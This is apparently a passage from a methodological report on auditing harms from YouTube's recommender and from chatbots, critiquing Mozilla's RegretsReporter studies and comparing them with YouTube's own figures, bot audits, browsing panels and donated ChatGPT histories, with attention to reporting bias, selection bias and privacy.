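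Hackett thought this seemed to corroborate the finding that misinformation travels faster than facts. But the assistants classed only about 4% of the reported videos they assessed as misinformation, so the median is almost no evidence of how fast misinformation spreads. There are more ordinary explanations. The reported videos may just have been newer, since videos often get many of their views soon after they appear. YouTube may also tend to recommend popular videos, in which case recommended videos would have more views than searched-for ones whether or not anybody regretted them. A fairer test would have compared regretted recommendations with other recommended videos of the same age.

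The other finding is that, where volunteers had sent a trail of the videos they watched beforehand, the assistants judged 43.3% of the regretted recommendations completely unrelated to it (43.6% in Mozilla's press release). One volunteer was watching an Art Garfunkel music video when YouTube recommended a video accusing the moderator of a Trump debate of bias. Another had been watching videos about the US military and was recommended one about a man humiliating a feminist. Mozilla concluded that regrettable recommendations are "often unprovoked".

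YouTube may have based a recommendation on something the volunteer watched long before the trail began. We don't know how often an ordinary recommendation is unrelated to the last five pages. Someone who has just listened to a song may still welcome a cookery video. Volunteers may also have been more likely to report a video when the change of subject startled them, which would raise the share of unrelated videos among the reports. Mozilla did not publish how many trails the assistants classified, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

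The finding does count against one possible defence of YouTube, that people get offensive recommendations because they have just watched something similar. In many of these cases they apparently had not. But the finding also fits poorly with Mozilla's description, in the introduction to its report, of YouTube drawing people down a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme videos, because a sudden jump from Art Garfunkel to political conspiracy is a different problem.

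### How many bad videos went unreported

Mozilla also compared its regret rate with YouTube's violative view rate, an estimate of the share of views that go to videos that break YouTube's rules. YouTube had begun publishing this rate earlier in 2021. Its *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* reports 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views for the last quarter of 2020, over 70% lower than three years earlier.

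*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) explains how YouTube estimates this figure from a random sample of views. Software gives each video a score for how likely it is to break the rules. YouTube divides views into four groups by score, with a fifth for videos that have no score. Every day it draws several thousand views at random from these groups, taking proportionally more from the riskier ones, and trained reviewers judge the videos. YouTube then weights each group's rate of rule-breaking views by the group's share of all views. For example, suppose there were only two groups. If 90% of views were low-risk and 0.1% of those were of videos that broke the rules, while 1% of the remaining views were, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.19%.

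YouTube's estimate was 0.17% for the third quarter of 2020 and 0.18% for the next two quarters, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Barnett, an MIT statistician whom Google paid for the assessment, considered the method sound but did not have access to the underlying data or evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions. Like Mozilla's interval, YouTube's margin of error covers only random sampling error.

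Mozilla noted that its own rate for recommendations, 13.9 per 10,000, was not above YouTube's 17, and took this as some support for the validity of its concept of regret. That was the wrong comparison. The 13.9 includes every reported video, and the assistants had found nothing unacceptable in 88% of the ones they assessed. If the same share of the recommended regrets were unfit, the rate would be

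13.9 × 12.2% ≈ 1.7 per 10,000 videos watched

which is only a tenth of YouTube's figure.

On the simplest reading, volunteers reported about one in ten of the rule-breaking videos they watched. They may have disliked some of the rest without bothering to report them, and failed to recognise others as false. They may also have enjoyed some, since someone who believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to regret a video that promotes it. A reporting tool would miss those videos even if it took no effort to use.

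One in ten is only a rough guess, because the two figures measure different things:

| | Mozilla's 1.7 | YouTube's 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose viewing | Volunteers on desktop computers | All users |
| Which videos | Recommended ones | Videos reached by any route |
| How unfit videos come to light | A volunteer reports them | Reviewers check a random sample |
| Who judges them | Research assistants | Trained reviewers, who can consult language experts |
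| Spam | Included | Excluded |
| Videos that are allowed but unfit to recommend | Included | Excluded |

The last two rows make Mozilla's number too high for a fair comparison. Google's *Transparency Report* says the violative view rate excludes spam, while spam and scams were among the assistants' more common categories. Without them, and without the videos that the assistants would have left on YouTube but not recommended, Mozilla's rate would be less than a tenth of YouTube's.

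Other differences could mean that the volunteers reported more than a tenth of the rule-breaking videos they saw. They may have been careful viewers who came across fewer such videos than most people do, or recommended videos may break the rules less often than videos people reach by other routes. The assistants may also have passed videos that YouTube's reviewers would have rejected, or been unable to watch some of the worst ones.

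YouTube's figure also depends on what the company bans, so it can rise even if people are not watching more harmful videos. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the rate in 2025.

### YouTube's reply

YouTube responded the day Mozilla published. In a statement printed in The Next Web's *YouTube recommends videos that violate the platform’s own policies, study finds* (2021), it said it had made more than 30 changes over the past year to reduce recommendations of harmful content, and that as a result, consumption of borderline content from its recommendations was "now significantly below 1%". It questioned Mozilla's definition of "regrettable" and said it could not review the validity of the data because Mozilla had not shared the full set. Tubefilter also relayed YouTube's claim that its own surveys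 showed users were satisfied with its recommendations.

None of this contradicts Mozilla's rates. One per cent is 100 in 10,000, about seven times the rate at which volunteers reported recommended videos. It could also be a large amount of viewing. Mozilla estimated that people spend 700 million hours a day watching videos that YouTube recommends, and 1% of that would be seven million hours. YouTube did not say how far below 1% the share was, and nobody could check it without a published definition of "borderline". The surveys are also limited evidence, because people can be satisfied with YouTube in general and still regret one video in 700.

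The complaint about the definition was fair with regard to harm, since the assistants had passed 88% of the videos they assessed. It is weaker against the finding about deleted videos, because YouTube had applied its own definition to at least some of them. Mozilla later credited the investigation with getting YouTube to change its algorithm. The investigation may have contributed to later changes, but YouTube had made the 30 changes cited in its statement before the results came out.

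The complaint about access was also fair, because Mozilla had published its analysis code but not the viewing counts behind its rates. YouTube said it welcomed more research and was exploring ways to let outside researchers study its systems. It already had records that could have answered some of the questions Mozilla's data left open. At a US Senate hearing in April 2021, Senator Chris Coons had asked the company to commit to releasing the number of times it recommends each video, but its representative would not.

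## The 2022 randomised experiment with the same kind of volunteers

In 2021 Mozilla compared complaints about different kinds of videos but could mostly only guess why they differed. For its next study, it ran a randomised experiment to test whether people who tell YouTube they don't want a recommendation then get fewer like it. The alternative, as Mozilla put it, was that YouTube's feedback controls were like pedestrian crossing buttons that do nothing.

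### One button, six groups

The rebuilt RegretsReporter extension put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video that volunteers watched or that YouTube recommended to them. Mozilla calls pressing it "rejecting" the video. The button looked the same to everyone who had it, but its effect varied. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each volunteer who agreed to share data to one of six groups, with equal probability.

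| Group | What the button sent to YouTube |
|---|---|
| Placebo | Nothing |
| Dislike | A dislike |
| Not interested | "Not interested" |
| Channel | "Don't recommend channel" |
| History | An instruction to remove the video from the watch history |
| No button | These volunteers had no button, but the extension still collected their data |

The later recommendations of the placebo group, which Mozilla also calls the control group, showed roughly what the other volunteers would have got without sending feedback. Outsiders can rarely run an experiment like this on a commercial system, but Mozilla didn't need YouTube's cooperation because the extension sent YouTube's ordinary feedback signals from the volunteers' own accounts.

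Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,838 people took part. Mozilla removed 116 as bots, scripts or "very unusual people", which left 22,722. YouTube made about 568 million recommendations to them, an average of about 25,000 each. Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, a public summary of the findings, calls these "videos analyzed", but the total includes repeat recommendations of the same video. Mozilla collected titles and other details for a little over six million videos.

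Only 6,147 volunteers rejected any videos, about five each. All the experiment's evidence on whether YouTube's controls work comes from these people, roughly 1,200 in each of the five groups that had a button.

### Deciding what counts as a bad recommendation

After a volunteer rejected a video, Mozilla paired that video with every later recommendation. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, which reports the results, gives the example of someone who rejects a vaccine-sceptic video and is then recommended a cat video, a music video and another vaccine-sceptic video. Of the three resulting pairs, only the last is a "bad recommendation", because its two videos are too similar, so the rate is one in three.

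A volunteer who has rejected five videos adds five pairs with each new recommendation, so volunteers who reject more videos have more influence on the rate. Mozilla also averaged by rejected video and by volunteer, and found no meaningful difference.

Twenty-four graduate students at the University of Exeter labelled 44,434 pairs. They judged 22% bad and 75% acceptable, and were unsure about the rest. They had a written policy on what kinds of similarity to look for, such as the same subject or similar political opinions. Mozilla contracted them for 20 hours each. If they worked no longer than that, they spent an average of less than 40 seconds on each pair, so they must usually have judged by the title and thumbnail. Mozilla threw out the work of a handful of students who made many mistakes, but did not include an agreement rate for the others in its account of the methods.

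Mozilla had 163 million pairs of videos to judge, so it trained a machine-learning model on the students' answers. The model compares the two videos' titles, descriptions and transcripts, checks whether they come from the same channel, and estimates the probability that they are similar. Using the model, Mozilla estimated a bad-recommendation rate of about 2.3% in the placebo group, meaning that about 2.3% of later recommendations resembled a given rejected video when the button sent no feedback.

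Mozilla's *Sharing our machine learning model for YouTube video similarity* puts the model's accuracy at about 93%. Because bad recommendations are rare, the model would raise about three false alarms for every bad recommendation it found if it wrongly flagged 7% of the acceptable pairs. Its error rate on ordinary pairs is probably far lower, because most pairs are obviously unrelated, while the labelled pairs used to test it included many difficult ones. Even so, Mozilla decided that the model was not accurate enough to measure the subtle differences between groups, and relied on the pairs that the students had labelled for those comparisons.

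### What each control achieved

Mozilla reported that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations compared with the placebo group. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, a dislike 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

The students began with random pairs, but only two or three in every hundred of those would have been bad. Mozilla soon switched to pairs with a wide range of model scores, which gave the students many more bad ones. Because the sample behind these figures was not random, its rates of bad pairs are far too high to describe YouTube's recommendations in general. Tubefilter reported 35% in the dislike group and 22% in the channel group. Together with Mozilla's percentages, those figures imply about 39% in the placebo group, compared with 2.3% across all pairs.

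The groups are still comparable if Mozilla chose pairs in the same way for each. Suppose two groups have 100,000 pairs each. In the placebo group 2,000 are bad, and in the other group a feedback signal has halved that to 1,000. The students label half of the bad pairs but only 2% of the acceptable ones:

| | Placebo group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Bad pairs labelled | 1,000 | 500 |
| Acceptable pairs labelled | 1,960 | 1,980 |
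| Rate among labelled pairs | 34% | 20% |
| Rate among all pairs | 2% | 1% |

The labelled rates greatly overstate how common bad recommendations are, but they rank the groups correctly. They also understate the signal's effect, since it prevented half of the bad recommendations but lowered the labelled rate by only about 40%.

Mozilla says in a footnote that its comparisons remain valid even though the rates are not representative. That is reasonable for the ranking of the controls but doubtful for the size of their effects. In the hypothetical example, the number of bad pairs per acceptable pair falls by about half, which is nearly the right answer. In Mozilla's data this ratio was about 39 to 61 in the placebo group and 22 to 78 in the channel group, a fall of about 56%. If Mozilla's sampling worked like the example, its claim that even the best control prevents less than half of bad recommendations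 is wrong. The real selection was more complicated, and Mozilla doesn't describe it in enough detail for anyone else to correct for it.

Mozilla also found that bad recommendations became less common over the weeks, while the effect of feedback stayed about the same. A volunteer who rejected a video and saw fewer like it a month later might well have credited the button, although some of that decline would have happened without it.

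Users can also make the opposite mistake and miss an effect that exists. Mozilla surveyed 2,758 people about YouTube's controls, and about a third said that using them hadn't seemed to change their recommendations at all, according to Gizmodo's *YouTube’s Algorithm Reportedly Doesn’t Care if You ‘Thumbs Down’ Videos*. In its public summary, Mozilla tells these users that "they're right", though in its own experiment all four signals had some effect. Users can't see the recommendations they would have got without pressing the button, so an effect of 11% would be very hard to notice.

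### What random assignment leaves open

Random assignment makes groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured, so each group should have contained about the same mix of irritable viewers, Portuguese speakers and horror fans. A difference in how readily people complain could have explained the whole 2021 gap between countries, but it is not a plausible explanation for differences between these groups. Quirks of the similarity model should also mostly cancel out when the groups are compared. Random assignment could not help with comparisons between countries or languages, and Mozilla chose not to publish any this time because it was not confident that the differences would come from YouTube rather than the model.

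The volunteers were still unusual because they were willing to install an extension from an organisation campaigning for changes to YouTube. The controls may work differently for people who rarely complain.

What should count as a bad recommendation is also debatable. In one of Mozilla's examples, a volunteer rejected a Fox News clip of Tucker Carlson talking about Justin Trudeau, and YouTube later recommended a Carlson clip about transgender people. The volunteer may have been tired of Carlson, of Fox News or of politics, or may have disliked only that one clip, and pressing the button did not record the reason. Mozilla conceded that one press should not necessarily suppress a whole topic for good. The students also judged only whether videos were similar, so a "bad recommendation" in this study might not be harmful.

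Volunteers' behaviour after rejecting a video could also have affected the results. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) point out in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* that volunteers could go on to watch similar videos, or use YouTube's own controls as well as Mozilla's button. If people in the placebo group used YouTube's controls, they were sending real feedback, which would make the signals look weaker than they are. The extension recorded each use of these controls, so Mozilla could have checked for this, but it did not report doing so.

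### YouTube's objection

YouTube replied that its controls were never meant to meet the standard Mozilla tested them against. Its spokesperson Elena Hernandez, quoted in Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, said that viewers could block a video or a channel, but that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. She added that the report did not take into account how YouTube's systems work. Mozilla complained that YouTube does not give researchers enough access to find out how those systems work.

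YouTube's objection can be checked against its instructions to users, in which it promises little about topics. The help page quoted in *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button doesn’t stop you from seeing videos you don’t want* (Lodewick, 2022) offered "several ways to influence these recommendations". Google's *Manage your recommendations & search results* tells viewers to select "Not interested" to remove a video from their feed. An 11% drop in similar videos is consistent with both statements, so the objection is fair for "Not interested".

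Google makes a much firmer promise about channels. The same page tells viewers that they can "make sure" videos from specific channels don't show up in their recommendations. When Mozilla tested this, about 0.4% of later recommendations in the placebo group came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% in the channel group. The channel control therefore prevented most of these recommendations, but not all.

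Volunteers may have caused some of the exceptions themselves. When YouTube launched the control in 2019, the technology news site 9to5Google noted that people might still see a blocked channel's videos if they subscribed to it or searched for it. Mozilla could not rule out that volunteers had gone back to channels they had blocked, but thought this unlikely to explain every case. YouTube's point about topics does not rebut this finding.

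### Tests with automated accounts

Liu and colleagues ran their own test in August 2022, using scripts that operate YouTube accounts as if they were viewers. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, opposition to religion, the American political left or the American political right. It then tried to clear that topic from its recommendations by repeating a single action 40 times. The results were very different from Mozilla's for some of the controls:

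| Control | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: fall in on-topic homepage recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% when used on watched videos, 30% on recommended ones |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

The automated test was small. The 88% fall was from 57 on-topic videos to 7, out of 200 homepage recommendations each time. But the fall was statistically significant for all four topics, and there was no significant change for accounts that did nothing.

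The studies probably disagree so sharply about "Not interested" because they measured different outcomes. Mozilla measured the button's effect in everyday use. Its volunteers rejected about five videos each, possibly on five different subjects, and then watched whatever they liked for weeks. Liu and colleagues measured the effect when an account repeatedly went through its homepage, flagged a video on the unwanted topic each time it found one, and watched nothing more on that topic. The button may have little effect when pressed once and a large effect when pressed dozens of times, but neither study tested this by varying the number of presses.

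Mozilla also counted recommendations in the sidebar next to a playing video, and found feedback less effective there than on the homepage. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any of the controls in the sidebar. They suggest that sidebar recommendations depend more on the current video than on anything the viewer did before.

On the homepage, pressing "Not interested" cut alt-right videos from 18% of recommendations to none, and videos from the political right from 26% to 2%. This undermines YouTube's statement that its controls do not filter out topics or viewpoints. Pressing the button once may not filter out a viewpoint, but a user who keeps pressing it could apparently come close to doing so.

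Few people are likely to be that persistent. Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults alongside the test and found that 44% did not know "Not interested" existed. People who had used the controls against unwanted recommendations rated "Don't recommend channel" the most effective, at 4.1 out of 5, followed by deleting videos from the watch history, "Not interested" and the dislike button. That ranking is much closer to Mozilla's results than to those of the automated accounts, as one would expect if Mozilla had captured ordinary use.

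A more recent study of TikTok shows how much later viewing can matter. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied automated accounts so that several had the same viewing history, then had each copy behave differently. In one experiment, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested".

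In a longer set of experiments, some accounts later went back to watching cooking videos. The videos became significantly more common again in all five runs for accounts that had only skipped them before, and in two of five for accounts that had pressed "Not Interested". YouTube's recommender may behave differently, but Mozilla's volunteers were also free to return to subjects they had rejected, which could have weakened the effects Mozilla measured. Kaplan and colleagues also note that a control can have a measurable effect and still fall short of what users expect.

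### Twice as much feedback from a different button

The group with no button let Mozilla test whether a more convenient control leads people to give more feedback. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, and Mozilla's took one. Volunteers with the "Stop Recommending" button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, counting their use of YouTube's own controls, compared with about 37 for volunteers without it.

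That difference was not statistically significant, because volunteers varied greatly in how much feedback they gave. As in the first study, one very active person can badly distort an average, and which group that person joins is a matter of chance.

When Mozilla looked only at volunteers who had given feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 per 1,000 videos with the button and 23 without it. This difference was significant, and the ratio, about 2.2, was almost the same as before. The button itself may have pushed some people past 50, which would have removed more people from the groups with the button and probably made the effect look smaller.

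Dropouts may be a bigger problem. In Mozilla's *Reviews for RegretsReporter*, one volunteer with no button asked what the point was of installing an extension they couldn't use. Mozilla had asked people in that group to keep it for at least a month. If the most impatient people left early, and they were also the most likely to complain, the group would have made fewer complaints than if they had stayed. Mozilla did not publish how many people stayed in each group.

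It is still quite believable that a more convenient button would double the amount of feedback, since small design changes can have much larger effects. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) cites an internal Meta document on a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. The document reports that 0.72% of people used the setting when they had to turn it on themselves, compared with 35% when it was on by default.

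Mozilla's own two studies also produced very different amounts of feedback. In the first, volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched. In the second, even without the heaviest users, volunteers with the button gave feedback 500 times per 10,000 videos, about 36 times the earlier rate. The studies collected feedback differently, so this does not mean that YouTube had become 36 times worse. The first extension made people open a video and send a form saying they regretted it. The second let them reject a thumbnail with one click, and Mozilla also counted ordinary dislikes in that study.

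The number of reports therefore depends on the form as well as the system. A more convenient button raises p, the reporting rate in the formula for expected reports. It probably also raises f, because people will use the button for complaints that don't meet the auditor's definition of harm.

A company could measure how a new report button affects reporting by showing it to a random half of its users. Both halves would encounter harmful outputs about equally often, so a large difference in the number of reports would come from the button. If false reports were rare, the experiment would give the ratio between the two reporting rates, which an auditor could use to compare counts from before and after a redesign. It would not give either rate on its own. A 2.2-fold increase could mean that users report 2.2% of the harmful outputs they see instead of 1%, or 88% instead of 40%.

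## Studies that record everything a user saw

An auditor who wants to learn what share of harmful outputs users report also has to find the ones they did not report. One way is to record everything participants see and have researchers decide afterwards what was harmful. This removes reporting bias, because researchers count a harmful output whether or not anyone complained about it, but selection bias remains because people still choose whether to take part.

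### Recording a panel of YouTube viewers

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded the browsing of YouTube viewers in the same months that Mozilla was launching RegretsReporter. They surveyed 4,000 Americans from a panel run by the polling company YouGov and offered extra pay to Chrome and Firefox users who installed a browser extension, which 1,181 people did. Between July and December 2020, the extension logged the pages they visited and saved a copy of each YouTube video page, including the recommendations next to the video. This let the researchers see what YouTube had offered as well as what people clicked.

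The researchers classified videos by channel rather than individually, counting every video from a listed channel. They combined experts' lists of 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and 290 "extremist" ones, such as white supremacist channels. This method catches videos that their viewers would never complain about, but it is crude. Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for more than a fifth of the time people spent on alternative channels. The method also misses other kinds of harm, such as the extreme dieting videos that a parent described to Mozilla in 2019.

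About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel. But 1.7% of participants (about 20 people, ignoring survey weights) accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% (about 7 people) accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. Their viewing was mostly deliberate. People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of the views of alternative videos, and the figure for extremist videos was 85%.

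Chen and colleagues also looked for "rabbit holes", which they defined strictly. A participant had to follow a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching, while not subscribed to any channel of that type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits and to 3% of participants.

### Harm spread widely or concentrated in a few

These results seem to conflict with Mozilla's. Mozilla received reports from 1,662 people, who sent an average of two each, so the problem looks like one that many people run into occasionally.

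Both findings can be accurate because the two studies mostly counted different events. People who subscribe to a channel rarely regret its videos, so Mozilla would have missed most of the viewing that Chen and colleagues recorded. Someone who was startled by an extremist video and closed it might well have reported it to Mozilla, but would have added only seconds to the total watch time in the other study. This could also explain why the studies differ on how people reach bad videos. Recommendations led to 71% of the videos that Mozilla's volunteers reported, whereas about half of the recorded views of alternative and extremist videos came straight after a page outside YouTube.

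The answer also depends on whether one counts people or hours. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 automated accounts. Each account watched 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds each, then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations. Channels the researchers had listed as problematic supplied at most 2.5% of the recommendations, but more than 32% of the accounts encountered at least one of these channels. Among accounts trained on the most right-wing videos, up to 40% did.

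A small share of problematic recommendations can reach many accounts. If an account follows 20 recommendations and each has a separate 2.5% chance of being problematic, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.975^20, or about 60%, so about 40% of accounts meet at least one. Auditors should focus on how many people are exposed when a single viewing can do harm, as when a child sees a gory video, and on the small group of heavy viewers when the harm comes from hours of immersion. User reports are better suited to studying harm from a single viewing.

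*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) also found a small, committed audience, in a much larger panel. It analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, recorded by the ratings company Nielsen. People who watched mainly far-right news channels made up about 0.05% of the panel in a given month and were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. Far-right videos were no more common late in a viewing session than at the start, which is evidence against recommendations steadily pulling people towards them.

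That panel also provides a rough benchmark for the share of reported videos that later disappeared from YouTube. Mozilla emphasized that about 9% of its recommended regrets had disappeared. When the researchers looked up the videos their panel had watched, 20% were no longer available, so many ordinary videos evidently disappear too. Mozilla's 9% could still be high, because its videos had less than a year to disappear, compared with up to four years or more for the panel's.

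### Separating the recommender from the viewer

Recordings show what people watched but not what they would have watched without recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) addressed this using the viewing histories of 125 people, most of them chosen because they watched far-right news. For each person, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos in the history. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar.

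On average, the videos were less partisan on the accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations than on the account that copied the real person's choices. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels.

This is consistent with Haroon and colleagues' finding that problematic channels became more common as right-wing accounts followed more recommendations. They compared later recommendations with earlier ones, while the copying experiment compared recommendations with what a real viewer chose. YouTube could recommend more problematic videos to right-wing viewers than to others, but still fewer than those viewers would pick for themselves. Automated accounts also lack some of the data the recommender may use about a real person. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking*, a 2026 audit of YouTube, points out that Google may draw on which news sites people visit, a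 possibility that earlier audits of this kind had not considered.

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, used real accounts instead. In autumn 2020 they had 1,639 Americans log in to YouTube and start from an assigned video. Some clicked whichever recommendation interested them most, and others followed a rule such as always clicking the second one. Republicans got more conservative recommendations than other people only when they could choose freely. On average, recommendations did not become more extreme in the direction of a person's own politics. But an earlier analysis of 527 participants, described in Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, found 14 people (about 3%) whose recommendations ended up both extreme and narrow, a group so small that it could easily go unnoticed in an average.

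Brown and colleagues also found that recommendations closely resembled whatever the person was watching. This strengthens the suspicion that sudden changes of subject prompt complaints, which would partly explain why 43% of Mozilla's regretted recommendations were unrelated videos. Such changes do occur, and *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) describes a study in which a program that followed recommendations went from videos about martial arts and tiny houses to conspiracy videos.

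*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. Giving people more one-sided recommendations changed what they watched but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The sessions lasted at most half an hour, and the results provide little evidence about the effects of years of use or the effects on especially vulnerable people.

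*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment with eight million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok. Replacing the recommender with a random selection of posts cut exposure to hateful posts by 27%, but overall use of the app also fell by 35%. The users most interested in hateful posts went looking for them. In this case the recommender clearly increased exposure, and so did users' own preferences.

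Together, the YouTube studies are strong evidence against the idea that the site's recommendations were radicalising large numbers of people in the early 2020s. Most cover the period after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, and nobody can rerun them on the earlier version. They are weaker evidence against Mozilla's narrower finding that volunteers complained more often about recommended videos than about ones they searched for, because few of the videos in those complaints would have been on a list of extremist channels.

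### Who agrees to be recorded

About 30% of the people Chen and colleagues surveyed installed the extension. The share was 39% in the nationally representative group, 31% among frequent YouTube users, and under 10% among people who had earlier expressed high levels of racial and gender resentment. Some of those who did not install it used a browser that could not run it. The researchers had recruited the third group because they expected its members to be especially likely to watch harmful videos, but they got recordings from only 97 of the 1,000.

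Weighting did not fully correct the sample. After weighting, 33% of everyone surveyed had voted for Donald Trump in 2016, compared with 19% of those who installed the extension. If Trump voters were more likely to watch far-right channels, those channels probably had a larger audience than the recordings show.

"Everything a user saw" is also an exaggeration. The extension covered only desktop browsers, and other studies let people switch the recording off. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) used a year of YouTube viewing records from a YouGov panel whose members could pause tracking at any time. Someone who pauses it before watching something embarrassing reintroduces reporting bias, and the records did not show when members had paused. The researchers therefore dropped anyone with fewer than 50 recorded videos, and the sample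 fell from 1,100 people to 338.

Donated chatbot conversations can also be incomplete. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) studied Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and let users remove sensitive passages before donating their chats. This protects users' privacy, but the removed passages may be the ones an auditor most needs.

This study is unusually informative about who donates because everyone answered the same survey first. The 237 donors had used the service for longer than the people who refused, disclosed more about themselves to the chatbot, and were more likely to be single. People who used it more intensively or reported higher well-being were less likely to donate. These differences could bias an estimate of harm in either direction. Lonely people who confide in a chatbot may have more harmful conversations than most, but having fewer of the most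 intensive users in the sample could hide some of the worst cases.

The researchers tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which uses the survey to estimate each person's chance of donating, then adjusts the analysis of the donated chats for differences between donors and non-donors. The model can account for differences the survey did not measure, but only under strong assumptions about how those differences are distributed. It works best when the researchers know of a factor that affects whether people donate but does not affect the outcome they are studying.

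### Donated conversations with chatbots

ChatGPT lets users download their complete history, so researchers can ask users for it without OpenAI's help. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They recruited and paid the donors through Clickworker, a website that offers small online jobs. Two thirds were men, and all were comfortable enough with computers to do paid work online.

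Other collections are smaller, and their samples are unusual in their own ways. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 donors through Prolific, a site that finds participants for research. The study required donors to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded occasional users. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) recruited 36 American students with campus flyers and payments of up to $20.

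These three studies aimed to describe how people use ChatGPT, not to find harmful answers, but an auditor could label the same kind of material for harm. Unlike a single pasted transcript, a complete history includes earlier conversations, so a reviewer can see whether the user had asked the model to play a villain the week before. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a 2026 study of ChatGPT's memory, the download also records which model answered, when it answered, and which answers the user rated.

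Recording everything a user saw could also reveal harms that build up slowly. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves, rather than asking for information or delegating a task, rose from a few per cent to about a fifth or more in all four countries.

Recordings can also differ sharply from what people say about themselves. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied whether people on Prolific use chatbots to complete paid research tasks. In a survey, 11% said they had ever done so. An indirect method that concealed each person's answer gave 14%, which was not significantly different. They then compared donated ChatGPT histories with records of completed tasks for 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these, 68% had used it on a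 task at least once.

The two samples are not quite comparable, since only about 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. But if those weekly users behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the people surveyed should have said yes. Concealing the answers made little difference, so embarrassment may not be the main reason they didn't. People may have forgotten the help, since it appeared in only 1% of recorded tasks, and they could forget a bad answer from a chatbot just as easily.

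Sehgal and colleagues also found that many people who had shared one kind of data did not share another. Of 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories, 425 (55%) later donated their Prolific records. Those who declined used ChatGPT about as much per day as those who agreed, but this comparison doesn't show whether the two groups used it for the same purposes.

### Public collections and company logs

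Researchers can also use conversations that are already public. The two best-known collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, contain roughly a million conversations each. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that their users chose an unusual website over the ordinary product, so the collections lean towards technical users. This makes them good for finding examples of a fault but poor for estimating how often ordinary users encounter it.

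Only the provider can draw a random sample of all conversations. OpenAI has published an analysis of a sample of ChatGPT conversations from a base of about 700 million weekly users. Anthropic's Clio system, according to Dai and colleagues, groups a batch of conversations with the chatbot Claude by similarity and then has Claude label each group. Neither method requires anyone to volunteer or complain, so both could avoid selection bias and reporting bias.

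But outsiders have to take the results on trust because, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note, the companies choose the categories and release only summary statistics, which nobody else can reanalyse. The categories can also be too broad for an audit. OpenAI's "Practical Guidance" category includes questions about both symptoms and religious practice, although a wrong answer about symptoms is much more dangerous. An analysis like this meets the definition of an audit only if someone outside the company can check it, for instance by labelling a random sample of the same conversations under supervision.

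Dai and colleagues consider reports and log analysis complementary, because reports point to problems while logs mostly show ordinary use. A classifier looking for known kinds of harm may also miss an answer that sounds sensible but is wrong for that particular user, who may be the only person able to notice.

### The cost to privacy

A donated history exposes all of a user's conversations, while a user report exposes only the exchange they chose to share. Half the donors in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study handed over at least 60 conversations, and a quarter handed over 193 or more. Some donors will have written about their partners, children or colleagues, who never agreed to take part.

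Removing names gives donors only limited protection, because a long history can still identify someone by their job, town and illness. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* uses the same archive to study risks to donors' health privacy. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* examines what donated histories reveal after anonymisation, and 212 of its donors in India also shared their Google searches and YouTube histories.

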